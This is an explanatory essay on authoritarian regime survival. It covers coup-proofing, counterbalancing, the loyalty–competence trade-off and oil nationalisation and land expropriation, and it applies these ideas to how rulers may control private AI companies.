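# Regime survival and state control of private AI companies

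## What are regime survival, coup-proofing and a rival power centre?

Regime survival means that a ruler and the group that rules with him stay in power. Political scientists use the idea to explain much of what authoritarian governments do, from how they organise their armies to how they treat newspapers. It assumes that leaders are, as Powell (2017) describes them, rational, self-interested actors who favour whatever policies help them keep power. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of economic research on dictatorship, likewise treats rulers' decisions as attempts to maximise the regime's chances of survival (Egorov and Sonin, 2026).

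Under this assumption, a ruler may have reasons both to strengthen the private companies that build powerful AI and to fear them. These companies promise growth, and armies and security services can use what they make. China's government investment funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, Quartz reported in 2026, citing an annual survey of the industry. But a company that grows rich, well informed and hard to replace may also become able to resist its rulers, which is a danger to a ruler who fears losing office. Egorov and Sonin list several similar dilemmas. For example, competent subordinates govern better but are more dangerous if they turn against the ruler, and seizing businesses gives the ruler their assets but discourages everyone else from producing.

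The companies in question are few, and the most capable are American and privately owned. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind. Chinese companies are some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap for models whose trained parameters anyone can download. He looked back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached each model's benchmark score. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

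Other measures give different estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. A month earlier, Quartz reported that the top American model led by only 2.7 percentage points. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "some months". Chinese AI companies can nonetheless grow very quickly. CAISI recorded that Z.ai, a Beijing developer founded in 2019, was valued at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at $65 billion by mid-July.

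### Three motives for control

A government may tighten its control of a private AI company to protect the public from harms such as fraud, unsafe products or leaks of personal data. It may be trying to protect the country from foreign rivals who could steal the technology or cut off its supply. Or the ruler may be trying to protect himself from people at home who could replace him.

One measure can serve all three purposes. Suppose a government orders developers to submit every new model to a state office before release. Officials could check whether the model helps amateurs make weapons, what a foreign army would gain from it, and whether it repeats criticism of the leader. They could also learn which companies are pulling ahead and who runs them. The order might be worded the same way whichever purpose the government had in mind.

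An observer therefore has to infer the motive from circumstances, and three are especially useful: the measure's timing, its targets and its exemptions. The measure may have come after an accident, during a quarrel with a foreign power, or a week after a company's founder criticised the government in public. A rule about dangerous products should reach every firm that sells them, including state-owned firms, so a rule that in practice reaches only the firm with the most popular owner needs further explanation. Exemptions often reveal even more, because a government that really fears a technology has little reason to excuse the ruler's relatives from the rules on it.

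None of these signs is conclusive. A regulator may start with the largest company because it does the most harm, but that company is also the one best placed to threaten a ruler. Officials may have wanted a rule for years for ordinary reasons and used a scandal to pass it. Most measures probably have mixed motives. An observer can reasonably ask whether fear of domestic rivals explains some feature of a measure that the other two motives don't.

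Outside observers need to distinguish protecting the country from protecting the regime. Official explanations are of limited use for this, especially in China, where official doctrine joins the two motives. China is a party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct state bodies or merge with them. China Daily (2025), a state-owned newspaper, summarised the doctrine in the government's May 2025 white paper on national security, which makes the people's security the ultimate goal, political security the fundamental task and national interests the guiding principle. According to a translation in the International Campaign for Tibet's *CCP regime dominance at the core of China's national security*, a critical commentary by an advocacy group, the core of political security is the security of the regime and the system, and its most fundamental aspect is to safeguard the Party's "leadership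 and ruling position". An analyst in The Tribune's *China's new national security, White paper reveals paranoia* explained that the wider security concept also covers AI and data. So a Chinese official who restricts an AI company in the name of national security may sincerely mean to protect the country, the Party's rule or both.

### Whose survival?

A regime is also different from its ruler. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines a regime by the basic rules, formal and informal, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. A regime in this sense can outlive its leader. After Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, and the same group kept governing by the same rules. In Iran, by contrast, the Shah and the monarchy both fell in 1979.

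Egypt's pattern is slightly more common. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45% of leadership changes brought the regime down. Rulers lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, roughly half as long as the average regime.

How far the two fates diverge depends on the kind of autocracy. The classification turns on who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security services:

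- In a dominant-party regime a ruling party has control, and can at times constrain the leader.
- In a monarchy a royal family has it.
- In a military regime the officers hold power as a body, and the leader has to answer to other officers.
- In a personalist regime one man decides on policy and appointments, with a narrow group around him. He may wear a uniform: Geddes and colleagues count a military strongman whom his fellow officers cannot restrain as personalist.

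In personalist regimes, the leader and the regime tend to lose power together. In monarchies, about 5% of rulers lose the throne each year but only about 2% of regimes end, and the gap is wider in party regimes. Military rulers are the least secure, and face a 16% to 20% risk of being ousted each year, compared with a risk of about 13% that their regimes will end.

Regimes also differ in what happens to rulers who lose office. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of ousted personalist leaders faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes. A personalist ruler has more to fear from losing office, so he will probably act earlier and more harshly against anyone who might remove him. This is an inference from data on rulers' fates, which do not cover companies.

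A leader can even make himself safer in ways that weaken the regime. In a later book chapter, *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report that personalisation, the concentration of power in one man, makes military-led regimes last longer but shortens the life of party-led ones. A party leader who strips his colleagues of influence may therefore make himself safer but his party's rule more brittle, and the death of such a leader is especially likely to set off a crisis. So if a company's owner has friends among the leader's colleagues, a move against the company may strengthen the leader against those colleagues and do nothing for the party.

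### Threats from below and from within

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) distinguishes two conflicts that a dictator faces. The first, the problem of authoritarian control, is with the masses he excludes from power. The second, the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, is with the allies he cannot govern without, such as generals, senior party figures and traditional elites.

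Svolik then counted how many rulers each danger removed. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means, and he could clearly establish how for 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205 of these, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16.

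The figures show who finally removed each ruler, but not what had made the ruler vulnerable. Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania counts as overthrown by the masses, yet he fell because the army stopped using force against the protesters. Insiders may likewise wait to act until crowds have made the ruler look weak. Egorov and Sonin also point out that the threat of a revolt can restrict what a ruler dares to do even if the revolt never happens. Rulers may therefore fear uprisings a great deal even though few succeed.

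Svolik traces the bitterness of these conflicts to two features of dictatorship. No independent authority can enforce an agreement between the ruler and his allies, and violence is always available as a last resort. The ruler can therefore rely on an ally's promise of loyalty only to the extent that the ally is unable to break it. Svolik derives two forms of autocracy from this. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler, which partly restrains him. An established autocrat, such as Stalin in his later years, has taken so much power that his allies can no longer make that threat, and he usually loses power for reasons unconnected with them. Stalin died of a stroke, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein.

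Svolik distinguishes the threat from a ruler's allies from the threat from the masses, and a ruler could fear the owner of a large company on both counts. The owner may be one of the allies; Svolik names business elites among the coalition that Hafez al-Asad assembled to secure his son's succession in Syria. If the company carries the conversations of millions of people, its owner may also affect how easily the masses can organise.

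### Coups, coup-proofing and rivals outside the army

In his count, Svolik uses "coup" more loosely than most researchers do, applying it to any forced removal by insiders. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier studies and chose a narrower definition. They define a coup attempt as an open, illegal attempt by soldiers or other elites within the state to remove the sitting chief executive, whether or not anyone is killed. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

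Each part of the definition excludes some events. A mutiny over rations is not a coup because the mutineers don't try to remove the chief executive. Mass protests, insurgencies and foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian invasion that drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979, are not coups because the participants come from outside the state. A leader who seizes extra powers for himself has not attempted a coup either. Civilian officials can attempt one. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power in 1962 but failed because he lacked support in the army.

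Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have an incentive to invent them as an excuse for repression. Among the alleged coups they checked against historical records, they rejected 167 because nobody had openly challenged the executive's authority. The same caution applies when a government accuses a businessman of conspiring against it. The accusation may reflect what the ruler fears or what he finds convenient, but it is poor evidence of a conspiracy.

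*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, defines coup-proofing as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military ...". The three regimes put trusted kin and co-religionists in critical posts, kept a second army beside the regular one, had security agencies watch each other, fostered professional expertise in the regular forces, and funded all of this. According to Quinlivan, Iraq and Syria diverted so much effort to guarding their rulers that their armed forces could not fight to their full potential.

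When a government knowingly weakens its own army to prevent a coup, that is evidence that it is putting the ruler's safety ahead of the country's security. The same reasoning can apply to industry. If a state damages companies it needs against foreign competitors, and the public gains no obvious protection, fear of domestic rivals becomes a more plausible explanation. The state may also have made a mistake, since governments often misjudge how much damage a regulation will do.

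Quinlivan's definition of coup-proofing concerns soldiers, and Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup requires plotters inside the state. A company founder with no public office cannot attempt a coup under the second definition, though he could finance officers who do. Applying the term "coup-proofing" to companies therefore extends it beyond its established meaning.

Both cases are examples of a rival power centre, which is a person or organisation outside the ruler's control with enough force, money, information or followers to threaten his position. The classic example is a general whose troops obey him before they obey the president. A religious leader with several million followers but no troops could also be one, as could a company, including one that builds AI, if its resources were large enough and the ruler could not easily take them away. A rival power centre need not be hostile.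 Where no court can enforce a bargain between ruler and owner, the owner cannot make even a sincere promise to stay out of politics binding, so a nervous ruler will look at what the owner could do.

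## How do rulers guard against armed rivals, and does it work?

In the decades after the Second World War, Arab rulers had good reason to fear their own officers. Quinlivan counts fifty-five coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Syria alone had three successful coups in 1949. But Hafez al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were both still in office when Quinlivan's study appeared in 1999, even though each had lost wars, and the Saudi royal family had held power even longer.

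Quinlivan traces this durability to the five kinds of measure that make up coup-proofing. He thinks the rulers used trial and error to adapt the tools that had brought them to power, rather than starting with a plan.

### Five kinds of protection

Each regime relied on a group whose members already trusted one another. In Saudi Arabia this was the al-Saud family, about 0.2% of the population. In Iraq it was Saddam's tribe, about 0.1%, and more broadly the Sunni Arab minority. In Syria it was the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12%. Ibn Saud, the founder of the Saudi kingdom, married into the families of allies and defeated opponents, which also let him watch them. Saddam used party files on members' tribal ties to choose trusted men for key posts, and he married two of his daughters to important officials. In 1976 Iraq's leaders, embarrassed by their dependence on kinsmen, banned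 public figures from using names that revealed a tribe or home town.

Quinlivan used Syria to estimate roughly how much of a country's security forces a small group can staff. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4% of Syria's population. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, while a conflict like Northern Ireland's may require 20. So a minority of this size could police the country if nearly all its young men served, but it could not also fill a large army. The regimes therefore had to arm people they did not trust, and they gave only their own people the posts from which someone could launch or stop a coup.

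They also built a second army to watch the first. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, which means setting up armed forces outside the regular military's command so that no single force can take power alone. According to Quinlivan, the second force has to be able to fight disloyal units near the capital's critical points, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. It needs the same kinds of weapons as the army, so that plotters take it seriously, and it should report to the ruler without going through the defence ministry.

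The Saudi National Guard recruits from tribes that stood by Ibn Saud during a revolt in 1929. In the 1970s the government moved the regular army to new military cities near the borders and placed large Guard units between the army and the capital.

In Iraq, the second army, the Republican Guard, grew until Saddam Hussein needed to guard against it too. It had little more than one brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980 and about seven by 1986. After a meeting in March 1987 about the danger of defeat, Saddam expanded it to twenty-eight. His home town could not supply that many men, so the Guard took in competent officers from the regular army and drafted college students. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard, whose duties included protecting the regime's core from the ordinary Republican Guard.

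Syria's counterweight nearly turned on the ruler. Asad had given his brother Rifaat command of the Defence Companies, which by 1982 had four brigades and priority for the newest tanks. Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that Rifaat planned to succeed him. In February 1984 two other parallel forces, the Special Forces and the Republican Guard, deployed in Damascus, and at the end of March Rifaat ordered his own men into the city. The sheikhs of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies. Rifaat gave way after the brothers met face to face. Asad sent him to Moscow with a planeload of other senior officers to wait for permission to return, and later reduced the Defence Companies to an ordinary division. As Quinlivan stresses, the other parallel forces had prevented a quick seizure of power. However, the threat had also come from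 a parallel force.

Secret police pose a different problem, because a regime can fall if they merely stop working, and they can also plot against it. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then Iraq's only security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. Iraq's rulers responded by creating more agencies with overlapping duties. One of them, the Military Security Service, had about 5,000 staff, enough to place agents in every army formation. Saudi Arabia divided the work among the interior ministry, the National Guard and the religious police. In Syria, perhaps three or four security chiefs had the right to telephone Asad directly. Quinlivan compares such agencies to sellers in a market with a single demanding buyer, which keeps them loyal and busy. Iraqi agents also had reason to be loyal because they had taken part in so much violence that they could not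 expect to survive a change of regime.

All three regimes feared their regular officers but still trained them in cadet academies and staff colleges, while trying to break down their loyalty to one another. Quinlivan's explanation is that a well-trained officer understands what could go wrong in a coup. Such an officer assumes that the parallel forces will fight, and concludes that he needs several times their strength. He then has to recruit more units, and each one adds conversations that an informer might overhear and people who have to be ready on the same day.

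Guarding against armed rivals is expensive. Saudi Arabia and Iraq could pay for it from oil revenue, and the Saudi state subsidized loyal tribes through the National Guard. Syria had less money, so it rewarded important supporters with import licences and let security officials profit from smuggling. In Saudi Arabia and Iraq, money also reached many groups outside the inner circle, who then had something to lose if the regime fell.

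### Do parallel forces prevent coups?

Quinlivan studied three regimes that had survived, so his cases can't show whether other rulers took the same precautions and fell anyway. He mentions other reasons why coups became rarer in leading Arab states: military governments had failed to solve their countries' problems, defeats had damaged officers' prestige, and civilian technocrats had gained importance.

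To compare failures with successes, the political scientist Erica De Bruin built a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État*). The dataset covers who supervised and staffed each force, how it was equipped and where it was deployed. These details matter because a police force with rifles in a distant province can do little to stop a coup. According to *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a Hamilton College interview with her, a real counterweight answers to the regime separately from the military and has access to the places that plotters need to seize.

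Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with separate armed forces. Counterbalancing may make plots harder to coordinate, because commanders in a unified army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, whereas the heads of separate forces rarely do. It may also give some soldiers a reason to resist. A new military government would see the old ruler's counterbalancing forces as a threat and might disband them, and the plotters can't convincingly promise otherwise.

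De Bruin looked for both mechanisms, resistance and coordination problems, in sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. Resistance mattered far more, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. De Bruin describes how counterbalancing affected the outcome of coups against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, Manuel Noriega in Panama and King Hassan II in Morocco.

Presidential guards may also help more directly, by keeping plotters from capturing the president. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, collected data on what happened to leaders during coups between 1950 and 2017. Coups were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader, and capture appeared less likely where the regime had already created a guard unit.

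However, counterbalancing was not associated with fewer coup attempts. De Bruin found that the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. She attributes this to resentment among regular officers, who see a rival force as a threat to their position. The type of force seems to matter, since new popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt, but she found no statistically significant link for presidential guards or militarised police.

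Three of her four case studies fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power, while Modibo Keita of Mali built a militia and fell. The exception is Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who fell after creating a presidential guard, the kind of force that looks harmless in the statistics. With only four countries, it's hard to know how much the exception matters.

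Counterweights can also make a coup bloodier, because soldiers who have a reason to resist may keep fighting. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but in her data an armed counterweight makes it more likely.

These results are hard to interpret mainly because rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to counterbalance. If a president hears rumours of a plot and sets up a new guard, and officers strike six months later, the data would show a new force followed by an attempted coup, even though the plot came before both. De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule this out. The same problem affects her finding that counterbalancing doesn't reduce coup attempts. If the rulers in most danger counterbalance the most, their new forces could deter some plots and the comparison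 might still show no benefit.

De Bruin's result on coup success is harder to explain away like this. If rulers counterbalance because they are in great danger, the coups against them would presumably have more support and succeed more often, yet they succeed less often. She also considered whether the strength of the regular military might explain the pattern, but found it only weakly related to both coup success and counterbalancing.

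Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster analysed data from 1976 to 2005 and found that leaders copy counterbalancing from states with a similar history of coups, but that having similar institutions was not enough. A ruler may therefore split his forces because of events in another country, not only because of danger at home. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, examines how dictators manage to counterbalance when the army might retaliate, and builds on research that finds timing essential. If rulers wait until the army can't easily strike back, any difference between countries with and without new forces partly reflects that timing.

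In a review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, wrote that his own research had left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He considers this consistent with her findings, but would like to know how her results on coup success change when counterbalancing is measured in other ways.

The sharpest scepticism about coup-proofing comes from Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses a dataset of coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups in the region became less frequent over time, but an incumbent's risk of falling to one during his time in office remained constant, even in regimes that had taken elaborate precautions. Both findings can be true if rulers stay in power longer. Suppose that half of all rulers eventually fall to a coup. A country with ten rulers in thirty years can expect about five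 successful coups, while a country with one ruler over the same period will have at most one, even though that ruler is just as likely to be overthrown eventually.

In Albrecht's view, coup-proofing ends cascades of coups and gives the ruler more time, but officers generally remain ready to act. They tend to attempt coups just after power has changed hands or when a ruler has stayed so long that he has become a lame duck. Their attempts are more likely to succeed when the central military leadership supports them.

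Albrecht and De Bruin both find that precautions against coups do little to reduce the urge to attempt one, and they differ mainly in emphasis. De Bruin counts a coup's lower chance of success as a real benefit, while Albrecht stresses that a ruler who has gained twenty years still can't relax. Those twenty years are nonetheless a large gain for a ruler who measures success by his own time in office.

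### The cost in fighting power

Many rulers have accepted serious military damage to gain that time. The 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours offers an unusually clean comparison. Shortly before it, the Soviet Union supplied Egypt and Syria with several hundred T-62 tanks each. Egypt put them in the brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the offensive in Sinai. Syria gave them to two armoured divisions and the Republican Guards, and held all of these units back from the opening attack. The three infantry divisions that made the initial assault had surprise and a careful plan but lacked the best equipment. The units with the T-62s joined later, in desperate attempts to break through. The Republican Guards apparently lost much of their T-62 force on the third day, when two battalions attacked on their own.

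In Quinlivan's account, soldiers in parallel forces are often better paid, better trained and more confident than the regulars. These forces still make a military less effective when commanders have to combine units that answer to different people. Iraq's chief of staff at the time of the 1990 invasion of Kuwait later said that the Republican Guard had carried it out without his knowledge. Iraq also kept Guard units around Baghdad during the ground war of 1991, when it badly needed good troops elsewhere.

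The damage varies by country. Saudi Arabia gave its regular front-line forces its best equipment, but its air force often limited the fuel for training flights, which restricted how far pilots could fly.

Iraq's arrangements served Saddam's aim of staying in power. In 1991 the army suffered a crushing defeat and large parts of the country rose in revolt, but Baghdad stayed quiet and loyal units put the uprisings down. The forces that Saddam had kept back from the war helped to save him, though it also helped that the regime controlled the food supply and that many of the capital's residents owed it their jobs.

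### Why weak rulers choose mediocre subordinates

Rulers also give up some competence when they choose subordinates, because able people are more dangerous if they turn traitor. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Egorov and Sonin, was the first paper to model it formally in autocracies. In a 2013 Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, one of the two called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but not precise forecasts.

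The model has three players: a ruler, a subordinate called the vizier, and an outside enemy who wants to replace the ruler. The ruler first picks a vizier, knowing the vizier's ability. An enemy then appears, who may be strong or weak. The vizier can't be sure which, but a more able vizier judges correctly more often. He decides whether to stay loyal or help the enemy. The plot then succeeds or fails, and if the ruler survives, he punishes a vizier who betrayed him.

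An able vizier is as honest as a mediocre one. Both would like to join a winning plot and avoid a losing one, but only the able vizier can tell the two kinds of plot apart well enough to risk joining one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vizier gains 10 by joining a winning plot, loses 20 by joining a losing one, and neither gains nor loses by staying loyal. A strong enemy wins if the vizier helps him and loses otherwise, while a weak enemy always loses. The vizier then gains on average from betrayal only when the chance that the enemy is strong exceeds two-thirds. A mediocre vizier can't tell strong enemies from weak ones, while an able one judges correctly nine times in ten.

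Against a secure ruler, only 10 of every 100 enemies are strong. The able vizier correctly identifies 9 of them, but he also mistakes 9 of the 90 weak enemies for strong ones. An enemy who looks strong to him is therefore strong only half the time, so he stays loyal. Against a weak ruler, 50 of every 100 enemies are strong. The able vizier correctly identifies 45 of them and mistakes only 5 weak enemies for strong ones, so an enemy who looks strong is strong nine times in ten.

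| Ruler | Vizier | Vizier's average result if he joins* | What he does | Enemies per 100 who topple the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Mediocre | −17 | Stays loyal | 0 |
| Secure | Able | −5 | Stays loyal | 0 |
| Weak | Mediocre | −5 | Stays loyal | 0 |
| Weak | Able | +7 | Joins enemies who look strong | 45 |

*The mediocre vizier joins blindly; the able one joins only enemies who look strong to him.

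The secure ruler can hire the able vizier without added risk. Hiring him would give the weak ruler a 45% chance of losing office each time an enemy appeared, so the able vizier would have to make that office worth over 80% more to justify the risk. A weak ruler will therefore usually settle for a mediocre vizier. But in this example, if more than two-thirds of enemies are strong, the mediocre vizier also does better by joining the enemy blindly, so his poor judgement no longer protects the ruler.

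A ruler might try to keep an able vizier loyal with rewards or threats. Egorov and Sonin point out that both methods are unreliable, because the vizier receives the reward only if the ruler chooses to keep his word and suffers the punishment only if the ruler survives.

Ability can weaken loyalty in another way. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, models a subordinate who has a task such as running economic policy and also decides in each period how loyal to be. His loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. If the ruler fell, a good economic manager might find work under the next one, whereas an incompetent manager, who owes his position to the current ruler, would probably lose it. The incompetent subordinate therefore has more reason to work for the ruler's survival, even if he is no worse at judging plots.

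In both accounts the subordinate's choice affects whether the ruler survives, but the subordinate doesn't become ruler. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a more recent model, developed with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the right-hand man can stage a coup and become ruler, and then faces the same problem of whom to trust. The ruler can also choose to have no right-hand man.

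This model implies three patterns. A ruler too incompetent to trust his chances in a contest for power recruits no deputy, because he would have to share too much of the proceeds to keep one from rebelling. A ruler also recruits nobody when the rewards of office are very large, because they would tempt any deputy. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin, who often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers who do recruit choose someone of middling talent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. A very able ruler can risk appointing a very able deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey, though Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptions that also depend on the right person being available.

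These historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it. A test would need a measure of each subordinate's ability that didn't depend on how his career turned out. Rulers can also end up with poor ministers for reasons unrelated to fear, such as favours owed to relatives or bad judgement.

The models also differ on who threatens the ruler. Gehlbach's deputy can seize power himself, which fits a general with troops near the capital. A rich civilian without soldiers is closer to Egorov and Sonin's vizier. He probably can't seize power himself, but he may be well placed to judge who can, and his support could help that person succeed.

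## When do rulers take over private companies, and when do they leave the owners in place?

A ruler who fears that a rich civilian may finance his enemies can deal with the civilian's company in several ways. He can leave it alone and collect taxes from it. He can nationalise it, transferring the company or its operations to state ownership. He can let the owner keep the company but direct it through licences, appointments, small shareholdings, contracts or threats. If the industry is new, he can stop it from growing.

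Powerful AI companies are too few and too recent for a statistical study of how rulers choose between taking over a company and leaving its owners in place. The best evidence comes from oil, farmland, foreign investment and the early railways, where researchers can compare more than a century of decisions.

### Why insecure rulers seize oil

National oil companies control about 90% of the world's oil and gas reserves, as Bauerle Danzman notes in *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion among five scholars about Paasha Mahdavi's book *Power Grab*. Duffield, another contributor, counts about sixty oil nationalisations between 1900 and 2020, spread fairly evenly from 1935 to 2015. The book's chapter *Why Nationalize?* (Mahdavi 2020) explains their timing partly by how secure each leader felt.

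Some governments set up a state oil company but let private firms go on producing. In other countries, the state company produces the oil itself and hires private firms only as contractors, if at all. Mahdavi calls this second arrangement operational nationalisation.

In Mahdavi's theory, a leader first learns that another country has won better terms from its oil companies. If the state then takes over production, it can raise output quickly and keep the money, which the leader can use to buy support. Later the state will probably earn less, because private companies extract oil more efficiently and state companies tend to neglect exploration and equipment. A leader who expects to lose power soon has little reason to care about these later losses. A secure leader expects to still be in office when they arrive, so he asks for a larger share of the revenue and leaves private firms in charge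 of production. In UC Santa Barbara's *Rigged States*, an article about his book, Mahdavi calls nationalisation a gamble that brings in money now "at the expense of future money".

Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal had earlier argued the opposite, that strong leaders are more likely to nationalise because they have other sources of revenue and fewer challengers waiting to exploit a failure.

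To test his theory, Mahdavi built a dataset covering 187 countries and 116 years, and used Bayesian statistics to combine it with interviews with oil experts. As the theory predicted, news of other countries' deals and the leader's prospects of survival each helped to explain nationalisation. He also compared two neighbours that learned about better revenue-sharing terms around the same time. Saudi Arabia, which had a strong regime, kept its oil industry in private hands in 1949, while Iran, whose regime was weak, nationalised in 1951 under Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh.

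Nationalisation is risky, but on average it seems to help rulers stay in power. Another chapter by Mahdavi, *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival* (2020), finds that it increases the state's share of oil revenue and makes both leaders and their regimes likelier to survive. But Mossadegh lost power in a coup only two years after nationalising. Musgrave, a specialist in international relations, points out that Western intervention contributed to his fall, perhaps decisively, and that later leaders could hardly have ignored this. The Shah took control of oil production in 1973, but the major oil companies largely prevented Iran from selling on the open market, and the monarchy fell six years later.

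The main weakness in the evidence is the measure of insecurity. Nobody can observe how likely a leader thought he was to fall, so the statistical analysis uses the age of the regime instead. Duffield notes that, by this measure, the Shah should have felt fairly safe in 1973. Iraq also fits the theory poorly, because its leaders changed often before 1968, but the more stable Baathist regime established that year nationalised production.

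Other factors may explain the difference between Saudi Arabia and Iran. The two countries may have differed in their technical ability to run an oil industry. They also faced different opponents, and Britain was arguably less willing to make concessions in Iran than the United States was in Saudi Arabia. Leaders also care about prestige. The Shah, who learned of a new Saudi deal from the radio, did not want to be seen accepting worse terms than his rivals.

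Bauerle Danzman offers another explanation for the same statistics. An oil company that expects to deal with a ruler for decades may give him what he asks for. If it expects him to fall, it may refuse and wait for his successor, which leaves seizure as his only way to get more money. Weak rulers would then nationalise because they couldn't negotiate, while secure rulers would leave the owners in place because the owners already complied. If she is right, private ownership under a secure ruler may be weak evidence that the owners are independent.

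### Seizing property to prove loyalty

A ruler can seize property to reassure his supporters as well as to raise money. A new ruler depends on the people who put him in power, and they have reason to doubt him, especially if he betrayed the previous ruler. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, argue that he can reassure them by taking the property of the elite that the previous regime favoured. He then loses the possible support of that elite and depends on the group that brought him to power.

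*A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation* describes a ruler who knows whether he is loyal to his backers, although they don't. He decides whether to expropriate the old elite, and the backers then either accept him or attempt a coup. The backers can learn about his loyalty from his decision because a disloyal ruler loses more by expropriating the old elite, whom he wanted to keep as an alternative source of support.

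This example uses invented numbers to show how the signal works. Suppose holding office is worth 60 to a ruler who doesn't have to share the proceeds, and a coup would succeed half the time. Expropriation lowers a loyal ruler's payoff by 10 and a disloyal ruler's by 40. The backers accept a ruler who expropriates and attempt a coup against one who doesn't.

A disloyal ruler who leaves the old elite alone has a 50% chance of keeping 60, so he can expect 30. Expropriating would make him safe but leave him only 20 after the cost, so he leaves the elite alone. A loyal ruler who did the same would share the proceeds equally with his backers and still face a coup, so he could expect only 15. He gets 50 by expropriating. Because only a loyal ruler expropriates, the backers can treat expropriation as proof of loyalty.

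The signal can fail in two ways. If even loyal rulers would lose more than they gain from expropriation, nobody does it and the backers learn nothing. If coups become more likely to succeed, a disloyal ruler may be frightened into expropriating too. With a 70% chance of a successful coup, he would expect a payoff of 18 from leaving the old elite alone, so he would prefer expropriation, which would give him 20 if his backers still believed the signal.

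The theory also predicts when rulers will leave property alone. Albertus argues in *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* that a ruler whose backers come from the old elite will rarely expropriate that elite, because he would be attacking his only supporters. Augusto Pinochet in Chile and the Somoza family in Nicaragua are examples.

Peru fits the theory well. General Juan Velasco took power in 1968 with other officers, most of them from poor provincial families. Landowners had long manipulated the army, and had used their newspapers and their control of exports to organise opposition to military rulers they disliked. Between 1968 and 1980, Velasco and his successor, Francisco Morales Bermúdez, expropriated about 15,000 properties, or 45% of all agricultural land. The military doubled in size, and its funding more than quintupled.

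Albertus used records of these expropriations to examine why the generals chose the land they did. They expropriated most where landholding was most unequal and large estates were most common. Very unequal departments had roughly twice as many expropriations as fairly equal ones. The generals did not concentrate on the poorest areas, and Albertus found little evidence that they were responding to guerrilla violence. Most of the land went to workers on the seized estates, who could have organised resistance, and little went to landless labourers or indigenous communities.

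Velasco's dislike of the landed oligarchy would also explain this pattern, but Albertus replies that the pattern continued after 1975 under Morales Bermúdez, whom few scholars consider equally hostile to the oligarchy. Loyalty and the removal of rivals are harder to separate as explanations, because the largest landowners were both those whose ruin would please the officers most and those best able to threaten the generals.

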